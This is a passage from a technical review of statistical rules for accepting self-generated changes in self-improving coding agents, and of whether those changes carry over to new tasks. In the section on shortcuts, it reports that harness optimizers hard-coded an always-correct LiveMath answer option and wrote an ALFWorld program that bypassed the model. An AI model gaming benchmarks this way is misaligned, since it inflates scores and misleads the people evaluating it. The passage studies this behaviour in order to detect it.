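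### A test that can stop at any time

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) solves the stopping problem by treating the comparison as a series of bets. The test starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets half of its current wealth on the candidate at each task where the two versions' results differ. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop adopts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

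Seven wins in a row bring the wealth to $1.5^7 \approx 17.1$, which is not quite enough. The eighth brings it to 25.6, and the loop adopts the candidate. If the candidate loses once along the way, nine wins bring the wealth to $0.5 \times 1.5^9 \approx 19.2$, so it needs ten wins.

The threshold of 20 keeps the chance of adopting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent to at most 5%. For such a candidate, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected wealth never rises above 1. Because wealth cannot be negative, if more than one in twenty of these candidates reached 20, their average wealth would exceed 1, which is impossible. This reasoning, known as Ville's inequality, covers every moment at which the test might stop, so checking after each task does not raise the chance of error above 5%.

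The fixed stake makes the test poor at detecting a candidate that fixes more tasks than it breaks but still breaks many. Wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the tasks where the versions differ. A candidate that fixes 12 tasks and breaks 8 is probably better than the incumbent, but it finishes with a wealth of 0.51. Harness edits often break nearly as many tasks as they fix, as they did in VERSE.

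ZayxShawn tried the test on small Qwen2.5 models whose prompts changed over time, not on coding agents. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by about 57 points. The keep-if-better rule made an average of 3.4 changes per run, but a separate check on 120 questions found no benefit from 42% of them. PACE only removed the harmful instruction, and reached the same accuracy with about 18% fewer evaluations. An ordinary paired test did equally well, so this experiment mainly shows that a very large gain is easy to detect. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, worth about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 points on average, while keep-if-better recovered all 18.

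In another experiment, no large gain was available, and the models' answers to the same question varied. The "keep if better" rule adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% brought no benefit, and the weakest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. PACE adopted fewer than one change per run, and accuracy stayed about the same.

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. Over 80 rounds of useless candidates, PACE could average up to four false adoptions, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one could be as high as 98%. The proof assumes that each new result has at most a 50% chance of favoring a useless candidate. Reusing the selection tasks can break this assumption, because earlier results on those tasks influenced which candidates were generated. ZayxShawn claims no guarantee for the loop as a whole and treats the effect of reuse as a question for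 experiments.

### A limit on false adoptions in the whole run

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set a limit for the whole run. Statistical Gödel Machines (SGM) keep the Gödel machine's principle that a change needs justification in advance, but they accept a statistical test in place of a proof. The limit applies to the chance of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement, whether it is harmful or merely useless. The protocol is as follows:

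1. Propose changes and, if desired, screen them on development tasks.
2. Choose one candidate, then freeze it along with the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. Give the test an error level $\alpha_k$, where $k$ counts the tests so far, and record it as spent before seeing any results.
4. Run both versions on freshly drawn confirmation tasks, and adopt the candidate only if it passes.
5. Continue from whichever version is now the incumbent. A failed or interrupted test gets no refund.

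All the levels together must not exceed a total budget $\delta$, such as 5%. One schedule that works for any number of tests is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}$$

The first test receives 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The sum of these levels never exceeds 5%, however many tests are run, because $\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}$ and the subtracted term in each level cancels the first term in the next.

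The main theorem states that the chance of any false adoption in the run is at most $\delta$. Let $H_k$ be the event that the $k$th candidate is no better than its incumbent, and $A_k$ the event that the loop adopts it. A valid test ensures that, whatever happened earlier in the run, a useless candidate passes with probability at most $\alpha_k$. The chance that the candidate is useless and also passes is then no larger than $\alpha_k$. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

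$$\Pr\left[\bigcup_k (H_k \cap A_k)\right] \le \sum_k \Pr[H_k \cap A_k] \le \sum_k \alpha_k \le \delta$$

The proof does not require the tests to be independent, so each candidate may depend on everything the loop has already learned. With a probability of at least 95%, every change adopted in the run is a real improvement, so the agent never gets worse. A loop that rejects every change also satisfies the theorem. The guarantee requires that the agent cannot rewrite the evaluator.

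The table shows how many wins a candidate needs when SGM uses the exact paired test.

| Losses | Keep if better | McNemar, 5% | PACE, 5% | SGM, first test | SGM, tenth test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 15 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 17 |

PACE requires more wins than SGM's first test because PACE's test allows early stopping. SGM can also use a betting test. With PACE's stakes, a candidate with no losses would then need 10 wins at SGM's first test and 19 at its tenth.

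Step 4 does not necessarily require new tasks. Wu and colleagues prove that a loop can keep drawing tasks at random from one fixed pool, as long as it freezes the candidate before each draw. The guarantee then covers only accuracy on that pool, so an agent could improve on the pool with every adoption and still gain nothing on other tasks.

### What SGM prevented in simulations

Wu and colleagues tested the protocol on a program that estimates integrals numerically. Only the number of intervals it used could change, with seven options between 8 and 64. The program's score was the share of 36 integrals that it estimated within a given error, so the researchers knew the true effect of every change. A change first had to do better on eight randomly drawn problems. It then went on to a betting test that used several stakes at once and up to 1,024 further comparisons. They ran each acceptance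 rule 2,000 times at each of two error tolerances, with 40 rounds per run.

| Tolerance | Rule | Runs with a false adoption | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 0.001 | 5% test for each candidate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | SGM | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| 0.001 | Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | Screening only | 0% | 61.0% | 320 |
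| 0.0001 | 5% test for each candidate | 0% | 61.0% | 859 |
| 0.0001 | SGM | 0% | 61.0% | 1,021 |
| 0.0001 | Reject everything | 0% | 33.3% | 0 |

At the looser tolerance, screening alone led to a harmful change in more than three quarters of the runs, but the final score was only 1.8 points lower than with SGM, evidently because later changes repaired most of the damage. SGM avoided this damage but needed almost nine times as many comparisons as screening alone. Its limit for the whole run gave no benefit over a 5% test for each candidate, which also made no false adoptions and needed slightly fewer comparisons. At the tighter tolerance, screening alone did as well as any test.

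A second simulation showed that the stricter budget can make the agent miss improvements. It drew each candidate's true gain at random and made every comparison a win or a loss. False adoptions occurred in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs with SGM and in 3.4% to 4.0% with a 5% test for each candidate. Nearly all of the false adoptions that SGM avoided involved changes with no effect rather than harmful ones. When the largest possible gains were 25 points, SGM adopted 5.0 improvements per run and the 5% test adopted 5.4. When the largest possible gains were 10 points, SGM adopted 0.3 and the 5% test adopted 1.3.

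Part of this loss came from the choice of stake, but no other test could have recovered all of it. At the tenth test, a 10-point improvement had a 4.6% chance of passing, and the best possible test with the same 512 comparisons would have given it at most a 14.6% chance. Wu and colleagues also prove that, when every test has a fixed maximum number of such comparisons, the agent adopts only finitely many changes, however long it runs. Resetting the error budget would let the agent continue, but the original guarantee would no longer hold.

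The protocol also tested two successive changes to an image classifier, with 25,000 comparisons per test. The first change, a lower learning rate, raised accuracy by 11.9 points and passed. The second had gained 0.4 points on the development images, but in the test it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the loop kept the existing version. A final check on other images measured the second change's gain at 0.04 points.

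With that many comparisons, a change worth only 0.3 points would have passed, which may be too little to justify a more complicated agent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) addresses this by requiring a minimum useful gain. Its rule calculates a lower confidence bound on the gain in each performance measure. The bound must exceed the minimum for at least one main measure, and it must not show a loss beyond a set limit for any protected measure. The rule rejects large gains on small samples as well as tiny gains on huge samples.

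### How many tasks a 5-point gain needs

For a simple version of SGM's test, Wu and colleagues give a number of paired tasks that is always sufficient. To detect a true gain of $\mu$ with probability $1-\beta$, it is enough to have

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points ($\mu = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.2$), the first test, with $\alpha_1 = 0.025$, needs $800 \times (1.921 + 1.269)^2 = 800 \times 10.17$, or about 8,100 tasks. The tenth test has $\alpha_{10} = 0.05/110$, which raises the squared term to 16.34, so it needs about 13,100. Both versions have to attempt every task, and SWE-bench Verified has only 500.

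The formula is pessimistic because it assumes only that each difference in score lies between −1 and 1. It therefore allows for the noisiest case, in which the versions differ on every task. Tasks where they agree contribute a difference of zero and add little noise. As Hu and Tang note, if the versions differ on a share $q$ of the tasks and the true gain is $\Delta$, the variance per task is only $q - \Delta^2$. A standard approximation for paired tests then gives these requirements for the same 5-point gain:

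| Share of tasks with different results | First test | Tenth test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 690 |
| 22% | 690 | 1,520 |
| 100% | 3,140 | 6,910 |
| Sufficient in every case | 8,140 | 13,080 |

An exact test needs slightly more than the approximation gives. The 22% row is probably the most relevant to coding agents. In repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, a coding agent's score on 500 tasks had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which implies that two runs of the same agent disagree on about 22% of the tasks. Even a small, harmless edit will therefore appear to fix some tasks and break others.

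### Limiting the share of bad adoptions

A loop that adopts 20 changes may not need all of them to be improvements. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a rule that limits the expected share of bad changes among those adopted. This makes it stricter than PACE, which sets no limit for the run, but more lenient than SGM.

TRUST also uses a betting test and an error budget, but its test becomes easier to pass as adoptions accumulate, because each mistaken adoption is then a smaller share of the total. If the budget is 10% and the run has 20 rounds, the first test has an error level of 0.5% before any adjustment. After four adoptions, the level is five times as high, or 2.5%. A language model may raise or lower this level for a particular candidate based on how promising the change looks, but only before the candidate runs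 on the selection tasks.

Two further settings affect how strict the rule is. A loss tolerance lets through changes that are slightly worse than the incumbent, because the test then only has to rule out a large loss, which takes less evidence than proving a gain. Wu and colleagues point out that these small losses can add up over many adoptions. A correction for reuse makes the bets less favourable on tasks that appeared in earlier tests. The developer has to choose the size of this correction, and the guarantee holds only if it is at least as large as the real bias from reuse.

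Gao and colleagues compared acceptance rules on agents that rewrote their own harnesses, using tasks from two question-answering benchmarks, HotpotQA and DROP, and a programming benchmark, APPS. On average, 45.6% of the changes adopted under the keep-if-better rule were not improvements, compared with 2.8% under TRUST. The largest drop in performance during a run averaged 5.0 points under keep-if-better and 0.05 points under TRUST. TRUST also had the highest average final gain, at 24.8 points. A statistical rule can therefore produce better agents as well as fewer mistakes, though the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the growing error level, the loss tolerance and the language model's advice.

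### Why strict rules did not win over whole runs

Hu and Tang's results with their instruction-rewriting loops were less encouraging. They compared the "keep if better" rule with three stricter ones: choosing on half the items and confirming on the rest, McNemar's test at 5%, and a Bayesian rule that used the typical effects of rewrites in earlier runs. The table shows the results with 16 selection items. The first column of figures gives the average change in accuracy on fresh items from one isolated decision, across all their settings. The other columns give the gains on test items after complete runs of 20 generations on TREC, the question-sorting task.

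| Rule | One decision, fresh items | Whole run, 1.5B model | Whole run, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if better | −0.47 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Choose, then confirm | +0.06 | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| McNemar, 5% | +0.06 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| Bayesian rule | +0.28 | 12.4 | 11.5 |

In isolated decisions, the keep-if-better rule made the instruction slightly worse on average, while every stricter rule avoided this. PACE's average change was also just above zero, at +0.02. Over whole runs, the advantage disappeared. Across all four combinations of model and task, the choose-then-confirm rule ended 1.6 points below keep-if-better and the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below, though neither difference is statistically significant. On TREC, McNemar's test trailed by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger.

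McNemar's test lost so much because it almost never allowed a change. Five wins without a loss on 16 items is a measured gain of 31 points, which few real improvements could show. In eight runs with each model, the test adopted two changes for the smaller model and one for the larger. The "keep if better" rule adopted 22 and 19, of which only four and three were harmful. With 16 items, the test adopted nothing on two other tasks, Banking77 and GSM8K, but this mattered less because "keep if better" changed accuracy little there.

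The right threshold depends on how good the proposals usually are, which a fixed 5% test ignores. If errors are independent between candidates, the rule that gives the largest expected improvement in a single decision adopts a candidate when its measured gain exceeds

$$\tau = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the candidates' true gains, and $e$ is the standard error of a measured gain. In Hu and Tang's earlier runs with the smaller model on TREC, the first rewrite had $\mu = 5.6$ and $s = 8.6$ points, while later rewrites had $\mu = -9.4$ and $s = 7.1$. With 16 items, a plausible value of $e$ is 9.7 points. The ideal threshold is then about −7 points for the first rewrite and about +17 for later ones, so the first is worth adopting even if it scores up to about 7 points worse. A 5% test uses a threshold of roughly +16 for both, which is about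 right for later rewrites but blocks the first, which provides much of the gain. With 256 items, the ideal threshold for later rewrites is only about 1 point, so keeping any rewrite that scores better is close to the best rule.

The Bayesian rule was meant to apply these thresholds, although it never adopted a candidate with a negative measured gain. It probably failed to help over whole runs because Hu and Tang reused the selection items. Lock-in, the advantage of an incumbent that scored well by luck, already makes the "keep if better" rule stricter as the run goes on, so adding a threshold would block more of the real improvements.

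These results are compatible with those for SGM and PACE. SGM's theorem concerns the number of false adoptions, and McNemar's test prevented nearly all of them in Hu and Tang's runs, but preventing false adoptions doesn't guarantee a better agent. In SGM's simulation with integrals, a test could use up to 1,024 fresh comparisons, which was enough to recognise the useful changes as well. Hu and Tang's loops had only 16 or 64 items, with no new ones added. With 64 items, McNemar's test still fell short on TREC, by 3.9 and 6.2 points, but on GSM8K it gained 2.7 points while the keep-if-better rule lost 1.1. A strict test sacrifices less improvement as evidence accumulates and as fewer of the proposals are good.

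PACE's clearest successes came from runs with either one very large improvement or no worthwhile ones, and such runs favor a cautious rule. Hu and Tang also saw the keep-if-better rule reduce accuracy in their exploratory runs, but not in the pre-registered ones. None of these experiments establishes how much evidence a coding agent should require. A harmful edit to a coding harness could impair the agent's ability to write the next edit, and a loop without an archive might not recover. That would make false adoptions more harmful than they are when the agent is editing a short instruction.

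### Does generation or validation limit progress?

A loop that has stopped improving may have run out of good proposals, or its acceptance rule may be rejecting them. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, prove how each of these limits progress. They begin by dividing a candidate's effect between the tasks that the current agent fails and those it solves. Let $Z$ be the agent's failure rate, $L$ the contribution of the failed tasks to the overall gain, and $D$ the average size of the change, up or down, on the solved tasks. Then

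$$\text{overall gain} \ge L - (1-Z)D$$

Suppose an agent fails 60% of its tasks. A candidate that raises the success rate on those tasks by 10 points adds 6 points to the overall success rate. If its success rate on the other 40% changes by an average of 5 points, the overall loss from those tasks is at most 2 points, so the net gain is at least 4. The proposed rule adopts a candidate only if the estimated $L$ is large enough, the estimated $D$ is small enough, and the guaranteed gain remains positive after allowing for error. These guaranteed gains add up over several adoptions.

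Now suppose that a loop generates $N$ candidates independently and sets a target for $L$ and $D$. Let $P$ be the probability that one candidate meets the target, and $P^+$ the smaller probability that it does so by a wide enough margin for the evaluation to confirm it. The chance $R$ that the loop adopts a candidate that meets the target satisfies

$$(1-\beta)\left[1-(1-P^+)^N\right] \le R \le 1-(1-P)^N$$

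where $\beta$ is the chance that any of the confidence intervals is wrong. If only one candidate in 50 meets the target and the loop generates four, $R$ is at most 7.8%, however good the validation is. If 30% meet the target but only 1% do so by a wide margin, the upper limit is 76%, while the guaranteed chance with $\beta = 0.05$ is under 4%. More proposals or a better proposer would help in the first case. More selection tasks would help in the second.

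A developer can tell which case applies by evaluating a sample of candidates, including rejected ones, on tasks used for neither generation nor validation. Cai and colleagues did this for a coding harness on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems. GPT-5.4 mini wrote 288 changes to the harness using three methods. To meet the target, a change had to gain at least 5 points from failed tasks, with an average change of at most 50 points on solved ones. In repeated trials on 56 separate tasks, 26% to 39% of the changes met the target, depending on the method, but validation on 48 tasks approved only two of the 288.

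A strict adoption rule can discard a large improvement to a coding agent when validation uses few tasks. One rejected candidate solved its tasks in 89 of 168 attempts, compared with 56 for the current agent. Its estimated gain from failed tasks during validation had been 14.6 points, but the lower confidence bound was 3.8, below the required 5.

The overall share of good candidates is less certain. The figures of 26% to 39% come from noisy estimates, so some of those candidates probably met the target by luck. The target also allowed large losses on tasks the agent could already solve. The agent had originally solved 17 of the 56 tasks used for the candidate just described, so the permitted change on those 17 could have lowered the overall score by up to 15 points, three times the required gain. Even so, the problem here seems to have been inadequate validation rather than a lack of good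 candidates. Hu and Tang's later rewrites suggest the opposite problem, since most were harmful and a more accurate test would mainly have rejected them with more confidence.

Validation becomes harder as an agent improves. Cai and colleagues' rule treats the whole permitted change on solved tasks as a possible loss, so above a certain level of performance it cannot approve any candidate. Measuring each candidate's actual losses removes this ceiling, but the remaining gains are small and take more evidence to confirm. In the worst case, each time the gap to a perfect score halves, the number of rollouts needed to tell an improvement from a decline at least doubles under any rule. With each halving, the procedure Cai and colleagues construct for such cases needs about four times as many tasks and four times as many attempts at each, or roughly sixteen times as many rollouts.

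## Do changes chosen on held-out tasks work on new tasks?

Self-improving agents have gained between zero and about 18 points on new coding tasks. Choosing a version by its score on held-out tasks helps somewhat more often than it hurts. It doesn't protect against shortcuts that work on every task in a benchmark, because they raise both selection and test scores. Testing on a different benchmark is better at exposing shortcuts, and most coding gains measured that way have been under 8 points.

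### Almost no gain on Terminal-Bench

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 proposal tasks, 10 selection tasks and 34 test tasks. The starting harness gave the model a shell as its only tool. An optimizer called Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) read records of attempts at the proposal tasks and rewrote the harness in up to five rounds. The team then ran the version with the best selection score on the test tasks. The table shows the average of two runs.

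| Model | Starting harness | Chosen harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% | −1.4 |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% | 0.0 |

Doubling the budget did not help. With ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63.0%.

Ten selection tasks would give little evidence of which version is better. Suppose one version is truly 5 points better than another, and their results differ on 22% of tasks, the same share as between two runs of the same agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study. On ten tasks, the better version would finish ahead only about half the time, tie about a quarter of the time, and lose about a quarter of the time.

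The test group was also small. With the same amount of noise, the standard error is about 6 points for each change in the table and about 3 points for the average. The experiment therefore rules out an average gain of 10 points but could easily have missed a gain of 5 points.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the edits encoded task-specific shortcuts, but their results suggest that the edits may instead have achieved little on any tasks. When the optimizer could use all 89 tasks and their tests, the average score on those same tasks rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little gain to lose on new tasks.

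Most of the edits were sensible, such as instructions to produce output early, copy fragile files before changing them and recheck the task's constraints before finishing. Some edits stopped the agent from finishing while a required file was missing. But a group of hard tasks remained unsolved, perhaps because they were too hard for the model with any harness.

Rewriting the harness helped much more in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Claude Opus 4.8 raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra from 21.1 to 38.2. But the agent rewrote its harness separately for each game and earned its score on that same game, so these results don't measure whether the changes transfer to new tasks.

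### Better versions or more attempts?

A loop that tests five versions of an agent on a task makes five attempts at it, so it will solve some tasks on a later attempt by luck, even if the versions are no better. Wang and colleagues therefore compared AHE with an equal number of attempts by the unchanged agent on all 89 tasks.

| Agent | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
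| Starting harness | 67.6% | 82.0% |
| Harness rewritten by AHE | 69.7% | 79.0% |

The unchanged agent solved slightly more tasks in five attempts than AHE. Most of this difference came from GPT-5.4 mini, which solved 74.1% with the starting harness and 64.6% with AHE. GPT-5.4 did better with AHE, solving 89.3% compared with 87.1%.

These figures assume that someone can run the grading tests to pick out a successful attempt, but users usually don't have such tests. When the agent had to judge its own five attempts and submit one, it scored 72.3%. AHE, also working without the tests, produced a harness that scored 67.4%, slightly below the starting harness's 68.2% in that experiment.

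Making five attempts costs five times as much as making one on every future task. A better harness would keep helping at no extra cost if its improvement carried over to those tasks, but here it did not.

### Dividing a gain into three parts

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide the gain on the proposal tasks into a part due to benchmark-specific shortcuts, a part due to extra computation, and a remainder. Their method compares the starting harness $H_0$ and the evolved harness $\hat{H}$ with two further versions:

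- $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ is the starting harness with as much computation as the evolved one uses, for example through several attempts at each task.
- $\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}$ is the evolved harness with its shortcuts disabled. An AI agent looks for them in the code, prompts and logs, and a person reviews what it finds.

If $S$ is a harness's score, the three parts are

$$O = S(\hat{H}) - S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}})$$

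$$T = S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0)$$

$$G = S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}})$$

Here $O$ is the part of the total gain, $S(\hat{H}) - S(H_0)$, that comes from the shortcuts, $T$ is the part that comes from extra computation, and $G$ is the rest. The method can disable only the shortcuts it detects, so Ding and colleagues treat $O$ as a lower bound on overfitting and $G$ as an upper bound on the improvement that would carry over to new tasks.

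For example, an optimizer called Meta-Harness improved a harness for Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on SWE-bench Verified. The score on 48 proposal tasks rose by 27.1 points, or 13 tasks. The new harness warned the agent whenever its patch added at least 12 lines or deleted at least 8, because successful patches in the search had usually been short. With the warning disabled, the agent solved three fewer tasks, so $O$ is 3/13, or 23% of the gain.

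The new harness also made 1.44 times as many model calls as the starting harness. To match this, Ding and colleagues gave the starting harness three attempts per task instead of two. It solved three more tasks, so $T$ accounts for another 23% of the gain. The remaining seven tasks, or 54%, came from changes such as a notice that an edit command had not modified any file.

Each part of this gain comes from only a few tasks. The calculation may also overstate the effect of extra computation, because it counts the third attempt whenever that attempt succeeds, while in practice the agent would have to choose which attempt to submit.

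Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and optimizer. In 21 of them, the gain on the proposal tasks was statistically significant. On average, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. The averages hide large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Shortcuts | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
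| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative association) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

Of the 21 cases, 13 came from ALFWorld and LiveMath, so the 54% mostly reflects those two benchmarks and would be a poor estimate for coding agents.

### Losses on SWE-bench without a detected shortcut

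On SWE-bench, the method found a shortcut in only one of the five harnesses with significant gains. Two of the other four did worse than the starting harness on 50 test tasks. These two harnesses, which ran on Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, had gained 8.3 and 12.5 points on the proposal tasks, and the method assigned both gains entirely to the remainder.

The remainder can include luck as well as improvement. Meta-Harness chose each harness as the best of several on the proposal tasks, and gains of 8.3 and 12.5 points are only four and six tasks out of 48. The significance test compares the winner with the starting harness but doesn't correct for how many candidates the winner beat. Shortcuts too subtle to detect could also have contributed. A remainder of 100% is therefore weak evidence that a harness will do well on new tasks.

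Test results were mostly disappointing on the other three benchmarks and SWE-bench. Excluding ALFWorld, the gain was smaller on test tasks than on proposal tasks in 13 of 15 cases, and less than half as large in eight.

### What a separate selection group added

Ding and colleagues also tested directly whether held-out selection improves the final agent. In 16 runs of Meta-Harness, they kept the version that scored best on the proposal tasks and the version that scored best on a separate selection group. The proposer received overall scores from the selection group but no individual results or traces. They then ran both versions on the test tasks.

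| Benchmark | Runs | Selection tasks | Test tasks | Average advantage of held-out selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 5 | 36 | 120 | +8.0 points |
| LiveMath | 5 | 18 | 124 | +0.8 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4 | 24 | 50 | +8.5 points |
| CREATE | 2 | 80 | 561 | −0.4 on its own scale |

The version chosen on the selection group did better in ten runs and worse in six. That count alone is weak evidence, since 16 tosses of a fair coin produce at least ten heads 23% of the time. The average advantage on SWE-bench is more encouraging, but it comes from four models and only 50 test tasks.

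In 14 of the 16 runs, the version chosen on the selection group still gained less on the test tasks than the search's own winner had gained during the search. Selection is limited to the versions the proposer wrote, so if every good-looking version contains the same shortcut, there is no better one to pick.

### Shortcuts that work in every split

This happened on LiveMath. Many of its questions include the same option, which states that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. This option appears in 21 of the 35 proposal questions and 53 of the 124 test questions, and it is the right answer every time. An agent could therefore score 43% on the test questions by choosing it whenever it appears, without doing any mathematics.

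All three optimizers in the study found the pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that searched for the sentence and returned that option. SkillOpt, which edits a document of instructions, made the option the default choice. AHE told the model to choose that option whenever a statement stronger than the best concrete option was true. With the Meta-Harness code, the smallest model answered all 53 of these test questions correctly but only 22 of the other 71.

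A selection group drawn from LiveMath would approve this code, because it helps there as much as on the proposal questions.

Making the test tasks somewhat different may not be enough either. In ALFWorld, an agent carries out chores such as heating a tomato or putting a mug on a shelf. Ding and colleagues kept three of the six types of chore out of the proposal tasks. Meta-Harness wrote a 503-line program that listed where objects are usually found, followed fixed recipes and never called the language model. The program solved every proposal task and 93.3% of the test tasks. The proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, may have seen the benchmark in training, which would explain how the program covered the three excluded types.

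Coding benchmarks have their own regularities. For example, a selection group from SWE-bench would favour DGM's rule of retrying when a patch touches only test files, because the rule suits every task there. A selection group with different kinds of request would be more likely to expose the rule's drawbacks.

### Gains on unseen tasks from the same benchmark

Some self-improving agents have made large gains on tasks they did not use in the search. DGM and *Hyperagents* both improved on the full Polyglot benchmark as well as on the 50 tasks used in the search. The full benchmark has 225 tasks, including those 50. Subtracting the number of search tasks each agent had solved before from its total on the full benchmark gives a rough count of its successes on the other 175. This assumes that it solved the same number of search tasks in the full evaluation.

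| System | Gain on 50 search tasks | Gain on full Polyglot | Estimated gain on the other 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, one run | 24.0 points | 16.5 points | 14 points |
| *Hyperagents*, median of five runs | 20.0 points | 18.3 points | 18 points |

The search score overstated improvement by about 10 points in DGM and about 2 in *Hyperagents*. Most of the improvement in both was real, even though neither system had a separate selection group for coding. The starting agents were crude, so there were general improvements to find. For example, DGM's agent gained a tool for replacing individual passages of a file.

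*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) provides a cleaner test on 166 Polyglot tasks not used in the search. Its system extends *Hyperagents* with a program that forecasts what a draft edit will do on each task. If the forecast score is lower than the parent's actual score, the proposer sees the forecast and may revise the edit once before the loop evaluates it.

The starting agent solved 16.27% of the 166 tasks. Over five runs of 40 generations, the median gain was 13.25 points (22 tasks) with forecasts and 5.42 points (nine tasks) with ordinary *Hyperagents*. A complete run with forecasts used about 3.4 times as many tokens, so extra search may explain some of the difference. Xie and colleagues also compared the systems at equal token use, using scores on the search tasks. Forecasts still led to better agents earlier in the search, but the advantage was much smaller.

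This system also used the same 60 tasks both to propose changes to the agent and to select among them. One of its best agents had been told to preserve spaces in exercises that transpose text, which probably helps with few other tasks. It also received source code and tests before it started editing, which could help with many tasks.

By contrast, a new version of the forecasting program replaced the old one only if it better predicted the five generations that ran after the proposer wrote it. In 19 of 28 such comparisons, the new version had a lower prediction error on individual tasks.

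Xu also reports gains from a loop that kept each new version of the harness if it ran properly and stayed within a limit on added code. After five rounds, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.3 and 5.0 points higher on held-out tasks from the same five benchmarks. The loop did not select by score, so luck in selection cannot have inflated these gains. Three independent runs with GPT-5.6 Sol each gained more than 4.5 points. Among weaker models, GLM-5.3-Flash gained only 1.9 points, which could be noise, and GPT-5.6 Luna finished below its starting score.

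### Other benchmarks, languages and models

An agent that succeeds on unseen tasks from one benchmark may have learned to code better, or only to do that benchmark better. Zhang and colleagues tested DGM's agents on benchmarks that weren't used to develop them. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent and 30.7% for the agent developed on Polyglot itself. Few tricks specific to SWE-bench would help on Polyglot, since most Polyglot tasks involve writing a solution from scratch in one file, often in a language other than Python.

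Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The agent developed on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. These percentages would fit a sample of 200 tasks. If that was the sample size, the difference is nine tasks and could be noise. The result in each direction comes from a single run of DGM.

Zhang and colleagues also ran DGM using only Polyglot's Python tasks. On the other languages, the resulting agent did about as well as one developed on all the languages. They also replaced the language model inside the best SWE-bench agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved harness solved 59.5% of 200 tasks and the starting harness 19.0%. With o3-mini, the figures were 33.0% and 23.0%. The harness therefore did not depend on one model, but this result is weak evidence about new tasks because the search had apparently used the same 200.

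Xu's results show that an average gain can exaggerate how well changes transfer to new tasks. On five benchmarks that had not shaped the harness, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 12.5 points more with the changed harness than with the starting one. Most of that gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, which tests information search. Scores on the other four, including the coding benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and DeepSWE, stayed close to their starting values.

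The tests cover different kinds of new task, so their results are not interchangeable:

| What was new | Test | Gain | Tasks used to choose the version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from the same benchmark | Wang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | 0.0 points on average | 10 selection tasks |
| Tasks from the same benchmark | Xie and colleagues, Polyglot | 13.3 points | Tasks the proposer had read |
| Later tasks in the same language | VERSE, March 2026 | Up to 8.3 points | 50 selection tasks |
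| Later tasks, mostly in other languages | VERSE, July 2026 | Up to 10.3 points | 50 selection tasks, all in Python |
| Another benchmark | DGM, SWE-bench to Polyglot | 14.7 points | Tasks the proposer had read |
| Another benchmark | DGM, Polyglot to SWE-bench | 4.5 points | Tasks the proposer had read |

The loops with the strictest separation did not produce the largest gains. However, the systems started from different harnesses and models, so we can't tell from the table how much separation contributed. DGM's agents started at 14% to 20% and had far more room to improve than the Terminal-Bench agents, which started at 54% to 72%.

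### Why strong agents are harder to improve

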